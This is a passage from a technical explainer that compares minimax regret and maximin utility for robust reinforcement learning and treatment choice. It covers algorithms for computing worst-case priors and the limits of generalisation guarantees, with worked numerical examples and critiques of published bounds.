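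Minimax regret can also ignore the trial data. Manski describes a result by the econometrician Jörg Stoye in which this happens when patients differ in a continuously varying characteristic, such as age, and the designer assumes nothing about how the treatment's effect varies with it. One patient's results are then no evidence about a patient of a slightly different age. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* notes a debate about which criterion is more prone to this in general, but judges that it is more of a concern for maximin in realistic problems.

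### Regret needs a benchmark for every environment

The designer can compute a policy's utility in an environment just by running it there. Computing its regret also requires U*(μ), the best achievable utility in that environment, which usually means solving each environment separately.

Estimating the best achievable utility, U*(μ), for every scenario can take more training steps than the robust policy itself. In a two-player cooking game, Villin and colleagues trained each agent for at most 40 million steps and used another 10 million steps per scenario to estimate the best achievable utility. Each kitchen has eleven scenarios, ten with different training partners and one with a copy of the agent, so the benchmarks alone take about 110 million steps per kitchen. Villin and colleagues suggest approximating the benchmarks or using only a sample of the scenarios. They also think that poor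 approximations may explain why regret did worse than utility in the cooking game. If the estimate of U*(μ) is too low, the environment looks closer to solved than it is, and the opponent gives it too little weight.

### Adding a policy can change the choice

Regret also depends on which policies are available for comparison. Suppose we return to the first two environments and add a policy C that loses 30 in environment 1 and earns 12 in environment 2.

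| Policy | Utility in 1 | Utility in 2 | Highest regret without C | Highest regret with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 4 | 12 |
| B | 0 | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| C | −30 | 12 | – | 40 |

Without C, an agent that must pick a single policy minimises its highest regret by choosing A. Adding C makes it choose B. C itself does badly by this measure, but it raises the best achievable utility in environment 2 from 4 to 12, which increases A's regret there. Randomising doesn't solve the problem, because the minimax regret policy still never plays C, yet adding C lowers its probability of playing A from 5/7 to 1/7. Adding C doesn't change the maximin utility policy.

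Minimax regret violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that adding or removing an option nobody would choose should not affect the choice among the others. Anderson and Zachary show that if an option is strictly the best in even one scenario, adding a suitable extra option can make it the minimax regret choice. Firms that submit competing projects to a planner can use this to manipulate the result. When the planner compares options two at a time, minimax regret can also produce cycles, in which one option beats a second, the second beats a third, and the third beats the first.

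Changing the formula for combining regrets doesn't avoid this. Anderson and Zachary consider rules that minimise a continuous, non-decreasing function of the regrets when there are at least three options. Any such rule that also satisfies the independence principle amounts to minimising expected cost under some fixed set of probabilities, so the designer would be back to choosing a prior.

Restricting the opponent to plausible priors doesn't solve it either. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) describes a player who believes that her opponent will make a certain move with a probability between 0.25 and 1. Judging by regret, she is indifferent between three of her four actions. If one of the three becomes unavailable, she is no longer indifferent between the other two. This can't happen if she maximises her lowest expected utility over the same probabilities.

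### How serious is the objection?

The statistician Herman Chernoff considered this a very serious objection in 1954. Manski recounts that Chernoff felt the presence of an undesirable strategy should not influence the choice among the rest, but didn't explain why. The economist Amartya Sen later argued that we can't settle the matter with such a principle without considering the context of the decision. Manski replies that we should ask whether violating the principle leads to worse outcomes. If there is only one minimax regret decision, no other decision does at least as well in every state of the world and better in some. If there are several, this is generally true of at least one of them. Manski therefore sees no good reason to reject regret on these grounds.

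*Maximin Safety* (2015) explains that adding an option can change the choice among existing options only if the new option is strictly the best in some state. So a new option that is worse than an existing one in every state can't act as a decoy. C changes the choice only because it is the best policy for environment 2. C is therefore arguably relevant after all, since it shows that A gives up more in environment 2 than the designer had thought.

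The reply seems fairly convincing to the extent that the designer can fix the set of policies in advance. If U*(μ) is the best utility any policy can achieve, it is a property of the environment, and there are no further policies to add. In practice, though, the benchmark is often the best policy found so far. If a longer search finds a simulator glitch that earns 12 in environment 2, the robust policy changes just as it did when we added C, even if no sensible agent would use the glitch in deployment.

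Utility is not clearly better than regret on principle either. Nordbrock (1974), in *A Rational Decision Criterion, the Iterated Minimax Regret Criterion*, listed eight properties that a criterion for statistical decisions should have, and noted that none of the common criteria has all eight. An iterated version of minimax regret has them all, but only when the decision problem meets certain conditions.

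### The same choice in statistical learning

Supervised learning has a similar problem when the test data differ from the training data. The learner picks a prediction rule f, whose risk is its expected loss on new data. A common approach, distributionally robust optimisation, minimises the highest risk over a family of possible test distributions. *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) proposes minimising the highest regret instead. The regret of f on a distribution is its risk minus the lowest risk of any available rule on that distribution.

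They show with a simple example that low worst-case risk doesn't ensure low regret. An outcome is 1 with probability μ and 0 otherwise, where μ can be anything from 1/2 to 1. The learner predicts a number f and pays the squared error. Its risk is

(f − μ)² + μ(1 − μ).

The first term is the regret. The second is noise that no prediction can remove, and it is largest at μ = 1/2. Minimising the worst-case risk gives f = 1/2, which has a regret of 1/4 when μ = 1. Minimising the worst-case regret gives f = 3/4, which has a regret of at most 1/16 and raises the worst-case risk only from 1/4 to 5/16. But f = 1/2 is still better when μ is below 5/8.

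Agarwal and Zhang also prove a guarantee for learning from n training examples. They assume that losses are bounded and change smoothly enough with the prediction, that the family of test distributions is finite, and that each test distribution is a reweighting of the training distribution with weights of at most B. Then, with high probability, the learned rule's regret on every distribution in the family is at most

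(lowest achievable worst-case regret) + O(B/√n),

leaving out factors for the complexity of the rules and the family. With squared error and a convex set of rules, the regret is instead at most a constant times the first term plus an error of order B/n. The bound is informative only if some single rule has low regret on all the test distributions. It also can't cover kinds of data that never occur in training, since no reweighting produces them.

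Another of their examples favours risk, and it shows menu dependence in a learning problem. Three rules have these risks on two distributions, where ε is a tiny positive number:

| Rule | Risk on 1 | Risk on 2 | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| f₂ | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| f₃ | 0.5 + ε | 0.4 | 0.5 + ε |

Minimax regret picks f₂ and minimax risk picks f₃. Agarwal and Zhang say f₃ is arguably the right choice, because it is almost as good as f₂ on the first distribution and far better on the second. If f₁, which neither criterion picks, were removed, minimax regret would also pick f₃.

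*Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Sub-populations* (Mo, Tang and colleagues, 2024) extends the approach to data that come in known groups, such as patients from different hospitals. It shows that, in linear regression, minimising the worst group's risk can mean fitting only the noisiest group. Suppose the best slope is 0 in one group, with noise variance 9, and 2 in another, with noise variance 1, and the predictor has variance 1 in both. The worst-case risk is lowest at slope 0, because any other slope adds error to the group that is already worst. Minimising the worst-case regret gives slope 1, with a regret of 1 in each group.

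This solution doesn't depend on the size of the groups. That protects small groups, but one unusual hospital among a hundred can pull the slope halfway towards its own. Mo and colleagues also treat the observed groups as a sample from a larger population and bound the worst-case regret for unseen groups that the observed ones can approximate.

### When each criterion fits

If the best achievable utility is the same in every environment, regret is a constant minus utility, so both criteria select the same policies. The more the best achievable utility varies between environments, the stronger the case for regret, provided that the designer can compute it reasonably well. Automatically generated environments often vary in this way, and some may be impossible. Anderson and Zachary found a small advantage for regret even without impossible cases. They drew random costs between 0 and 1 for three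 options in two equally likely scenarios, and the average cost was 0.329 under minimax regret and 0.343 under minimax cost.

Utility fits better when the agent must not fall below a certain level of performance. Villin and colleagues give the example of avoiding casualties in surgery, where knowing that no other policy would have done much better is little comfort. Utility is also the practical choice when the benchmarks needed for regret take too much computation, as long as the designer has removed hopeless and nearly hopeless environments. In the original two-environment example, the designer should choose the maximin utility policy if anything below 2 counts as a disaster, because the minimax regret policy earns only 1.14 in environment 2. This holds even though the minimax regret policy has the higher average under a uniform prior, 4.14 against 2.86.

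## How is a worst-case prior computed?

If a designer could list every deterministic policy, a linear program would find the worst-case prior and the minimax regret policy together. The program chooses a lottery σ over the policies and a number t, and makes t as small as possible subject to

Σ_d σ(d) R(d, μ) ≤ t for every environment μ.

In the two-environment example, the constraints are 10(1 − q) ≤ t and 4q ≤ t, where q is the probability of policy A. Minimising t gives the minimax regret policy found earlier, q = 5/7, with t = 20/7. The dual of this linear program attaches a weight to each constraint, and the optimal weights, 2/7 and 5/7, are the worst-case prior. *Sharp Minimax Theory for Randomized Experiments* (2026) uses a similar method for an estimation problem in which the whole decision rule is a list of n + 1 numbers, and solving the dual again gives a least favourable prior.

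Sequential problems have far too many policies for this, so practical methods start with some prior and some policy and alternate between improving each.

### Gradient descent-ascent

Kleine Buening and colleagues mainly use gradient descent-ascent, which changes the policy and the prior by a small step in each round:

1. Sample environments from the current prior and run the current policy in them.
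2. Adjust the policy to lower its average regret. A policy gradient method does this by making an action more probable after a history if episodes containing that choice tended to earn more.
3. Raise the weight of each environment in proportion to the policy's regret there. In the utility version, lower each weight in proportion to the utility.
4. The weights no longer add up to 1, so replace them with the nearest valid prior. This is called projection.

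Step 3 is simple because the Bayesian regret is linear in the prior, so its derivative with respect to the weight on μ is R(π, μ).

We can do a few rounds by hand, using exact regrets, updating q directly and setting the step size to 0.05. Start with q = 0.5 and a uniform prior. The regrets are 5 in environment 1 and 2 in environment 2, so step 3 raises the weights to 0.75 and 0.60. Projection subtracts 0.175 from each, which leaves 0.575 and 0.425. If p is the weight on environment 1, the derivative of the Bayesian regret with respect to q is 4 − 14p, which is −3 at the start, so q rises to 0.65.

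| After round | q | Regret in 1 | Regret in 2 | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 5.00 | 2.00 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 3.50 | 2.60 | 0.575 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 1.48 | 3.41 | 0.598 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 4.00 | 0.549 |

The solution is q = 0.714 and p = 0.286, so after three rounds q has overshot and p is further from its solution than when it started. If we keep going, the pair falls into a loop of about 17 rounds, with q ranging from roughly 0.1 to 1 and p from 0 to 0.9. Smaller fixed-size steps slow the cycling but don't stop it, because each simultaneous update pushes the pair slightly away from the solution.

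The averages are much better. Over one loop q averages 0.715, and a policy with that q has a highest regret of 2.86, which matches the value of the game to two decimals. The average of p is 0.41, still well off. A designer who doesn't know the solution can detect this from two bounds. The highest regret of any policy is an upper bound on the value of the game, and the lowest Bayesian regret achievable under a given prior is a lower bound. Under the averaged prior that lowest regret is 2.35, so the value must lie between 2.35 and 2.86. Smaller steps and a longer run narrow the gap.

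Kleine Buening and colleagues' algorithm returns one policy and prior picked at random from the run. In 7 of the 17 rounds of the loop above, q is exactly 1, so the designer would often get pure A, whose highest regret is 4. Drawing a new policy at random from the saved ones before every episode would fix this, because a random mix of policies performs like their average.

### What the convergence result guarantees

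Kleine Buening and colleagues prove convergence for finitely many environments, a fixed horizon T and a softmax policy with a separate adjustable number w for each history and action:

π(a | h) = exp(w_{h,a}) / Σ_b exp(w_{h,b}).

They first show that the Bayesian regret is smooth with constant T²(|A| + 1), where |A| is the number of actions. This limits how fast the gradient can change as the policy and prior move. A general theorem from *On Gradient Descent Ascent for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Problems* (2019) then implies that the algorithm finds an ε-stationary policy within

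O( |A|³T⁶ · ((T⁴ + σ²)Δ_Φ/ε⁶ + Δ₀/ε⁴) · max{1, σ²/ε²} )

rounds. Here σ² bounds the noise in the gradient estimates, Δ_Φ measures how far the first policy's worst-case regret is from the lowest possible, and Δ₀ measures how far the first prior is from the worst one for that policy.

This bound is much too large to predict running times. With two actions, a horizon of five steps, exact gradients and ε = 0.1, the leading term is about 8 × 10¹³ times Δ_Φ, ignoring constant factors. Doubling the horizon multiplies this term by about 1,000.

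The smoothness constant also seems too small. The proof assumes that the mixed derivatives are zero, which is not true in general. These derivatives measure how a change in the prior alters the policy's gradient. In the two-environment example, the mixed derivative with respect to p and q is −14. Including these terms adds at most about T²√n to the constant for n environments, so the policy still converges, but the bound gets larger as environments are added.

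More seriously, a stationary policy need not solve the game. Let Φ(π) be the highest regret of π in any environment. A policy is ε-stationary if a smoothed version of Φ has slope at most ε at that policy. (Φ needs smoothing because it has a kink wherever the worst environment changes.) The slope can be small on a plateau as well as at the minimum. Suppose a single number w controls the example's policy through q = 1/(1 + e^(−w)), and q is 0.001. The policy's regret in environment 1 is 9.99, close to the worst possible, but the slope of Φ with respect to w is only about 0.01, so a designer who set ε to 0.02 would accept the policy.

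Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that they have no guarantee for parametric policies such as neural networks, or for Dirichlet priors. Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025) have since given a guarantee for many neural policies in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, as long as the list of training environments is finite. They assume that the network's weights are bounded and that the policy keeps exploring with some small probability. They also make the policy learn much more slowly than the prior, keep a minimum probability on every environment, and add α times the prior's entropy to the opponent's objective to reward it for spreading probability across environments. The number of rounds then grows like 1/ε⁴ for small ε, though the result is again only a stationary policy.

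The entropy term stops the circling, but it also changes the solution. In the two-environment example with α = 1, p stays at 2/7, but q rises from 0.71 to 0.78 and the highest regret rises from 2.86 to 3.12. With α = 0.1, the highest regret is 2.88. In their experiments, Monette and colleagues drop several of the theorem's assumptions because performance was worse with them. For example, they usually replace low-scoring environments with new ones during training, which the theorem does not cover.

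### Moving a Dirichlet prior

When the set of environments is infinite, the algorithm can't store a weight for each one. Kleine Buening and colleagues instead adjust the parameters of a Dirichlet-product prior. For each state and action, this prior has one positive parameter αᵢ per possible next state i. (These have nothing to do with the α that multiplies the entropy.) The algorithm samples an environment μ from the prior, measures the policy's regret there, and changes the parameters so that environments like μ become more likely the higher the regret was:

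αᵢ ← αᵢ + δ R(π, μ) [ψ(Σⱼ αⱼ) − ψ(αᵢ) + ln μᵢ].

Here δ is the step size, μᵢ is the probability of next state i in the sampled environment, and ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of the log-gamma function. The term in brackets is the derivative of the log-density of μ, and it averages to zero over environments drawn from the prior. For the utility version, we replace R(π, μ) with −U(π, μ).

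Suppose there are two next states and both parameters are 1, so every value of the first state's probability is equally likely. The sampled environment leads to the first state with probability 0.9, and the policy's regret in it is 2. The bracketed terms are 0.89 and −1.30. With δ = 0.1, the parameters become 1.18 and 0.74, and the average probability of the first state rises from 0.50 to about 0.61.

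The Bayesian regret is generally not concave in these parameters, so the search can stop at a prior that is only locally the worst. A worst prior may also not exist. In the earlier example of a single choice between two actions, the regret approaches its upper limit as all the parameters shrink towards zero, but cannot reach it because they have to stay positive.

### Training with teammates

Villin and colleagues apply gradient descent-ascent to their teamwork scenarios. Some of these contain several copies of the agent, and the theory above doesn't apply to them. The minimax theorem and the convergence proof both assume that a policy's utility is the average of the utilities of the deterministic policies it mixes, which can fail when each copy randomizes separately. Suppose two copies earn a point if they both go left or both go right. "Always left" and "always right" each earn 1, but a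 policy that flips a coin earns only 1/2 on average, because each copy flips its own coin.

The solution is to let older versions of the policy control the other copies. These copies stay fixed during each update, so the agent faces an ordinary single-agent problem. This is an approximation because the copies later switch to newer versions of the policy.

They also draw a scenario at random 5% of the time, regardless of the prior. Otherwise a scenario whose weight had dropped to zero would never come up again, and the algorithm would not detect if the policy became bad at it. Each of the cooking game's eleven scenarios therefore comes up at least once every 220 draws on average. Even so, the prior fluctuated much more than the policy, and they smoothed the prior's learning curves heavily before plotting them.

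### Cutting planes

With few environments and a short horizon, we can search for the worst-case prior directly. The cutting-plane method of Kleine Buening and colleagues requires an oracle, a procedure that returns a Bayes-optimal policy for any prior. For a task with five steps, an exhaustive search over the tree of possible histories can find that policy.

The method picks a prior β′ near the centre of the remaining candidates and uses the oracle to find the best policy π′ for β′. If π′ has lower Bayesian regret under another prior β than under β′, then β can't be the worst-case prior, because the agent could use π′ under β and get less regret than the lowest achievable under β′. The method discards all such priors and repeats.

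In the two-environment example, this is bisection. At p = 0.5 the best policy is A, whose regret falls as p rises, so the method discards everything above 0.5. At p = 0.25 the best policy is B, whose regret falls as p falls, so it discards everything below 0.25. Two more queries, at 0.375 and 0.3125, narrow the interval to between 0.25 and 0.3125, which contains 2/7.

With more environments, finding the exact centre takes a lot of computation, so the method estimates it by random sampling. Each cut then removes at least a third of the remaining volume with high probability. For 16 environments the priors fill a 15-dimensional space, and at that rate shrinking the region tenfold in every direction takes at most about 86 cuts. This is a modest number, so the hard part is the oracle. If the oracle's policy for each prior is within ε of optimal, the search can find a prior whose lowest achievable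 regret is within ε of the true worst case.

A small linear program over the policies collected along the way can also find the mixture with the lowest maximum regret.

### Averaging best responses

The workshop paper *Reinforcement Learning with Unknown Reward Functions* (Eysenbach, Tyo and colleagues, 2019) studies environments that differ only in their rewards. It uses fictitious play, in which each player repeatedly finds a best response to the average of the other's past play. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that these averages converge to a solution in a finite zero-sum game.

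In their example, the agent picks a number from 0 to 20, and its loss is the squared distance to a hidden goal, which is 0 or a number from 11 to 20. Without averaging, if the agent picks 0, the opponent's best reply is goal 20. The agent then moves to 20, the opponent switches to goal 0, and the cycle repeats forever. Under fictitious play, the averaged prior approaches an equal mixture of goals 0 and 20, for which the agent's best choice is 10.

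Eysenbach and colleagues finish by training a Bayes-optimal policy for the averaged prior and call the result the minimax policy. This step works in their example, where 10 is the only best response to that prior, but in the two-environment example the same step could return pure A. The theorem they cite requires the policy's average loss under the prior to equal its highest loss in any environment, and A doesn't meet this requirement. Keeping the average of the policies is safer.

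Fictitious play can also be slow. They note that its convergence time grows exponentially with the number of pure strategies, and every possible setting of a neural network's weights is a pure strategy.

A multiplicative update has a much better bound. *Epsilon-Minimax Solutions of Statistical Decision Problems* (2025) uses the Hedge algorithm, which multiplies the weight of each option by an exponential function of how well it has just done. With I options and losses of size at most M, it comes within ε of the minimax solution after

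⌈2M² ln(I)/ε²⌉

rounds. The options there are decision rules, much as Androulakis and Dimitrakakis put weights on policies. In a Markov decision process there are too many policies to store a weight for each, but we can put the weights on the environments instead. In each round t, the agent trains a Bayes-optimal policy π_t for the current prior β_t, and the opponent then multiplies the weight of each environment by exp(η R(π_t, μ)), where η is a step size.

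This procedure solves the game to within ε. Let v be the value of the regret game. Because π_t is a best response to β_t, its Bayesian regret L(π_t, β_t) is at most v. Hedge ensures that, for every environment μ, the average of R(π_t, μ) over the rounds exceeds the average of L(π_t, β_t) by at most ε. So a policy drawn at random from π₁, π₂, … has an expected regret of at most v + ε in every environment. If each training run falls short of a best response by at most δ, the bound rises to v + ε + δ.

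Unlike the result for gradient descent-ascent, this result bounds the distance from the actual solution, but Hedge requires a full training run in every round. For 16 environments, regrets of at most 5 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 14,000 rounds, far more than the 86 cuts above. However, Hedge needs only the regret in each environment, while cutting planes also require sampling from a high-dimensional region.

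Montiel Olea and Zubova (2026), in *Approximate Minimax Estimation of a Bounded Normal Mean via Stochastic Mirror Ascent*, apply this kind of update to the prior in the one-shot problem of estimating a number between −m and m from a single measurement with normally distributed error. They prove that the computed prior is close to the true least favourable prior and has nearly the same value. Their formula sets the number of rounds in the millions when m = 3, and running them took about two hours on a personal computer. In simulations, far fewer rounds were usually enough.

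Fictitious play can also do much better than its worst-case bound. In *On the numerical approximation of minimax regret rules via fictitious play*, Guggenberger and Huang (2025) use it to find a rule for choosing between two treatments after observing 300 patients on each. There are about 10^13,637 deterministic rules to mix, even after using symmetry to reduce them. In 2,000 rounds and 51 minutes, they found a rule with a maximum regret of 0.006939, compared with a known minimax value of 0.006940. Their maximum regret figure is probably slightly too low because they searched only a grid of success rates. They report that giving recent rounds more weight than a plain average does worked well, and they compute upper and lower bounds on the value as they go, like the 2.35 and 2.86 above.

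In the treatment-choice example, the agent's best response takes little computing time, because Bayes' rule shows which treatment is better after each possible set of results. Most of the time goes into the opponent's search for the success rates that are worst for the agent. With a finite list of Markov decision processes, the agent's best response is usually the slower step because it requires a full training run, while the opponent only has to compare the agent's regret on each process.

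## What is proved about environments that were not in training?

A guarantee for new proportions of the training environments follows from the definitions, but any guarantee for environments that never appeared in training depends on an assumption about them and is only as reliable as that assumption.

### New proportions of the same environments

Let v be the lowest utility of a policy π in any training environment. For every prior β over those environments,

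U(π, β) = Σ β(μ) U(π, μ) ≥ Σ β(μ) v = v,

because the weights add up to 1. The earlier bound on Bayesian regret follows in the same way.

This argument holds for any policy, and the maximin utility policy has the highest v. The guarantee also covers an opponent that watches earlier episodes before picking the next environment, as long as the policy starts each episode afresh. Villin and colleagues write that the maximin policy can only improve when the prior moves away from the worst case. More exactly, its utility can't fall, but it may stay the same. In the two-environment example, the policy earns 20/7 under every prior.

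A policy that is optimal for every mixture of the training environments can be suboptimal in a new environment whose probabilities are an average of theirs. Suppose an agent gets one practice pull on either of two levers, then one pull that counts. In environment 1 the red lever always gives a point and the blue lever never does, and in environment 2 the reverse is true. A policy that tries red and switches to blue if red fails earns 1 in both environments, so it earns 1 under every prior over them. In a new environment, red gives a point 60% of the time and blue 40%, independently at each pull. These probabilities are a 60:40 average of those in the two training environments, but the policy earns only 0.52 on average, while choosing red every time earns 0.6.

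A 60:40 prior draws one environment for the whole episode, so the practice pull reveals which one it is, but in the new environment one of the two is in effect drawn again at every pull. A designer who trains only on the extremes of a simulator setting, such as very low and very high friction, therefore has no guarantee for the values in between.

### What the 2023 proofs cover

Villin and colleagues credit Kleine Buening and colleagues with proving that worst-case distributions are well suited to domain transfer. But the 2023 proofs all concern priors over a given set of environments, and none covers environments outside that set. The credit is accurate if "domain transfer" means a change in the proportions of environments within the set, but most readers would take the term to mean more.

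A designer can avoid the problem of new environments by enlarging the training set until it contains every possible transition function for the given states and actions. Then no environment with those states, actions and rewards is new. But the guaranteed utility cannot rise as the set grows, and it may fall to nothing, as it did when we added the walled-off maze.

### New environments close to the training ones

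Villin and colleagues do prove something about new environments, for the teamwork setting. Each of their scenarios consists of a number of copies of the agent and a list of teammates. They define the distance between two scenarios with the same number of copies as

d(σ, σ′) = max_s Σ_i Σ_a |π_i(a | s) − π′_i(a | s)|,

where π_i(a | s) is the probability that teammate i takes action a in state s. They pair up the teammates in whichever order makes this distance smallest. (For teammates that remember earlier moves, the maximum has to run over histories instead of states.) With one teammate and two actions, a distance of 0.5 means that the probability of each action differs by at most 0.25.

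A finite training set is an ε-net for a larger set of scenarios S if every scenario in S is less than ε away from some training scenario. Villin and colleagues state that the utility of any policy then differs between the two neighbours by less than

εT²‖ρ‖/2,

where T is the number of steps and ‖ρ‖ is the largest absolute reward in one step. The horizon is squared because a small change in a teammate's behaviour can alter the reward at any of the T steps, and can also send the episode down a different path for all the steps that remain.

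For regret, the allowance doubles to εT²‖ρ‖, because moving to a neighbouring scenario can both lower the policy's own utility and raise the best achievable utility.

The guarantee follows quickly. Let v be the maximin policy's lowest utility in training, let σ be the scenario in S where it does worst, and let σ′ be a training scenario near σ. Then

U(π, σ) > U(π, σ′) − εT²‖ρ‖/2 ≥ v − εT²‖ρ‖/2.

The set S can be infinite. The allowance is the same for every policy, so the worst-case prior helps only by raising v. But if the training scenarios all belong to S, no policy's worst case over S can exceed v, so the maximin policy's worst case over S is within the allowance of the best possible.

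No such result holds for average utility. Suppose a policy earns 3 with one training partner and 12 with each of nine others, an average of 11.1. If every partner in deployment resembles the first, the average will be close to 3. The ε-net condition allows this because it requires every new scenario to be near a training scenario but does not limit how many can be near the same one. Villin and colleagues conclude that the average on the true set can be as low as the worst case.

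### Checking the constant

The constant T²/2 seems slightly too small. Let D_k be the largest possible difference in utility between two neighbouring scenarios with k steps left. With one step left, only the current reward can differ, so D₁ ≤ ε‖ρ‖. With k steps left, the current reward contributes up to ε‖ρ‖, the changed probabilities of the next state contribute up to ε(k − 1)‖ρ‖, and later differences contribute D_{k−1}. So

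D_k ≤ εk‖ρ‖ + D_{k−1},

and adding up the steps gives D_T ≤ εT(T + 1)‖ρ‖/2.

The published induction uses a formula that equals zero at the last step, but the proof's calculation for that step gives ε‖ρ‖. A later line also drops a 1 from the sum. The stated bound can fail in a one-step game where the reward is +1 if a teammate goes left and −1 if it goes right. Suppose one teammate goes left 50% of the time and another 70%. The distance between them is 0.4, and the expected rewards are 0 and 0.4. With ε = 0.5, the published bound allows a difference of only 0.25.

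The correction matters less as the horizon grows. It raises the allowance by a third at T = 3 and by 0.1% at T = 1,000. If rewards can't be negative, the published bound still holds, because the gap between the best and worst reward is then at most ‖ρ‖ instead of 2‖ρ‖. This halves the corrected allowance to εT(T + 1)‖ρ‖/4, which is never more than the published εT²‖ρ‖/2.

### What the bound is worth in the Prisoner's Dilemma

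Villin and colleagues tested this setting with the three-round Prisoner's Dilemma. They trained against nine partner policies and drew 512 test partners within ε = 0.5 of the training ones, so the closeness assumption holds by construction. The largest payoff is 5, and the allowance is

0.5 × 3² × 5 / 2 = 11.25.

The maximin utility policy's worst training result was 3.00, so the theorem guarantees a result of at least −8.25 against new partners. This bound is true but uninformative, because no payoff in the game is negative and every policy is guaranteed at least 0. The regret bound is also uninformative. The minimax regret policy's worst training regret was 3.79, and adding 22.5 gives an upper bound of 26.29, but regret can't exceed 15 because nobody can earn more than that in three rounds.

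A sharper calculation helps only a little. Bounds of this kind come from the simulation lemma, which limits how much a policy's value can differ between a model and the real environment. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) attributes the lemma to Kearns and Singh and notes that its error grows with the square of the effective horizon. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel, 2024) shows that the usual versions are quite loose because of how they treat compounding errors in probability, and become vacuous when the agent discounts future rewards only slightly.

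The sum above has a similar weakness, because it can count the same divergence more than once. We can instead follow two partners at distance 0.5 until they first act differently. We can match their random choices so that, if they have agreed so far, they differ in the next round with probability at most 0.25. The chance that they have differed by the end of rounds 1, 2 and 3 is then at most 0.25, 0.44 and 0.58. The loss is at most 5 points in each round from their first difference onward, so the expected total loss is at most 6.33 points.

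| Calculation | Allowance | Guaranteed utility |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected, rewards of either sign | 15.00 | −12.00 |
| As published | 11.25 | −8.25 |
| Corrected, no negative rewards | 7.50 | −4.50 |
| Counting only the first disagreement | 6.33 | −3.33 |

The measured worst case against the test partners was still 3.00, because a policy that defects until its partner first cooperates is guaranteed 3 points with any partner. This guarantee follows from the rules of the game and is much stronger than the one based on the distance.

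The problem gets worse over longer horizons. If rewards can't be negative, the most an agent can earn is T‖ρ‖, and the published allowance is εT/2 times that maximum. The bound therefore guarantees nothing once ε reaches 2/T. For an episode of 1,000 steps, the length Kleine Buening and colleagues use in their larger tasks, a bound of this form is informative only if ε is below 0.002.

Covering all possible partners that closely would take an enormous training set. Even in the three-round game, a partner that never randomises is defined by seven choices: one in the first round, two in the second (one for each move the agent might have made) and four in the third. So there are 2⁷ = 128 such partners. No training partner can be within 0.5 of two of them, because at the first point where they differ, one certainly cooperates and the other certainly defects. An ε-net for all partners therefore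 needs at least 128 training partners at ε = 0.5. With five rounds, it needs more than two billion.

### The same kind of bound for other tasks

Hidaoui, Ebead and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, prove a similar result for teams of agents that learn from recorded data. Their tasks include robot warehouses with different layouts. They assume that moving from one task to another changes any policy's utility by at most L times the distance between the tasks. The regret on a new task is then at most

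r + 2Ld,

where r is the policy's highest regret on any training task and d is the distance from the new task to the nearest training task. The factor of 2 has the same origin as before: the policy may do worse on the new task while the best policy does better.

Minimax regret training makes r as small as possible, so this theorem offers some support for worst-case priors. Hidaoui and colleagues, however, weight the training tasks equally and emphasise d, which shrinks as the designer adds tasks similar to those in deployment.

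They warn that the smoothness assumption can fail when tasks differ abruptly. Their suggested distance is also very sensitive to small changes, because it takes the largest difference over all states and actions. If we move one wall in a maze, a step that used to succeed now always fails. The distance between the old and new mazes' transition probabilities is then as large as it can be, even if the agent never goes near that wall.

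The distance is also hard to compute, so they used the similarity of hand-picked task features instead. On held-out tasks, their multi-task models scored on average 3.2 times as high as single-task models. This fits the theorem but doesn't test it, because they measured neither L nor d.

### If new environments come from the same distribution

The designer can avoid using distances by assuming that the sampled environments and the deployment environment are independent draws from one unknown distribution. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2024) uses this assumption to certify a finished policy. In one example, a drone must reach a target without hitting obstacles, in wind that varies from day to day. The designer trains on some of the sampled environments and keeps the rest for verification.

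The chance that N independent draws all miss the worst fraction r of environments is (1 − r)^N. With N = 300 and r = 0.015, this is about 1%. So if we knew the policy's exact performance in 300 held-out environments, we could be 99% confident that it has at most about a 1.5% chance of doing worse in a new environment than in the worst of the 300.

In practice, the designer has only a limited number of runs in each environment. Schnitzer and colleagues use these runs to find a plausible range for each transition probability, then evaluate the policy at the worst values in the ranges. For the drone, they certify a 71.0% chance of completing the flight safely. With 99% confidence, at most 2.7% of new environments give the policy a lower chance than that, and the share they measured was 0.3%.

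This result is far more informative than the one for the Prisoner's Dilemma, but it limits only how often the policy falls short, not by how much. The drone could still crash every time in a rare kind of weather.

*Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2026) removes the need to model transition probabilities. The method uses only the results of test runs, so it also works for simulated walking robots with continuous states. It applies to any fixed policy, whichever training distribution produced it. A designer could therefore train on a worst-case prior and certify the policy afterwards, as long as the verification environments come from the deployment distribution, not the worst-case prior.

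The certificate weakens if deployment differs from the verification sample. If no group of environments becomes more than B times as common, a 2.7% risk can grow to at most 2.7B%. This limit is 27% for B = 10, but for B = 40 it exceeds 100% and is uninformative. The 2026 paper leaves transfer from simulation to reality for future work because the real task may not come from the distribution that supplied the test tasks.

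The same restriction applies to language models trained on problems with automatically checkable answers, such as mathematics and coding. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) extends its guarantee to a different distribution of problems only when labelled data from that distribution are available.

### If the designer knows how far away the target is

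Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimism Principle Can Be Effective*, assume that the designer has data from several source environments and none from the target. The designer does know a number Γ such that, for every state and action, the target's next-state probabilities are within Γ of those in each source. For each source, Zhang and colleagues score a policy by its performance in the worst environment within Γ of that source.

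The target is one of these environments, so the score f(π) can't exceed the policy's true utility in the target, U(π). Let π_f be the policy with the highest score and π* the best policy for the target. Then

U(π*) − U(π_f) ≤ U(π*) − f(π_f) ≤ U(π*) − f(π*).

The first step holds because f never overstates utility, and the second because π_f has the highest score. So the loss from using π_f is at most the amount by which the score understates the utility of π*. A less pessimistic score gives a better guarantee, as long as it still never overstates utility.

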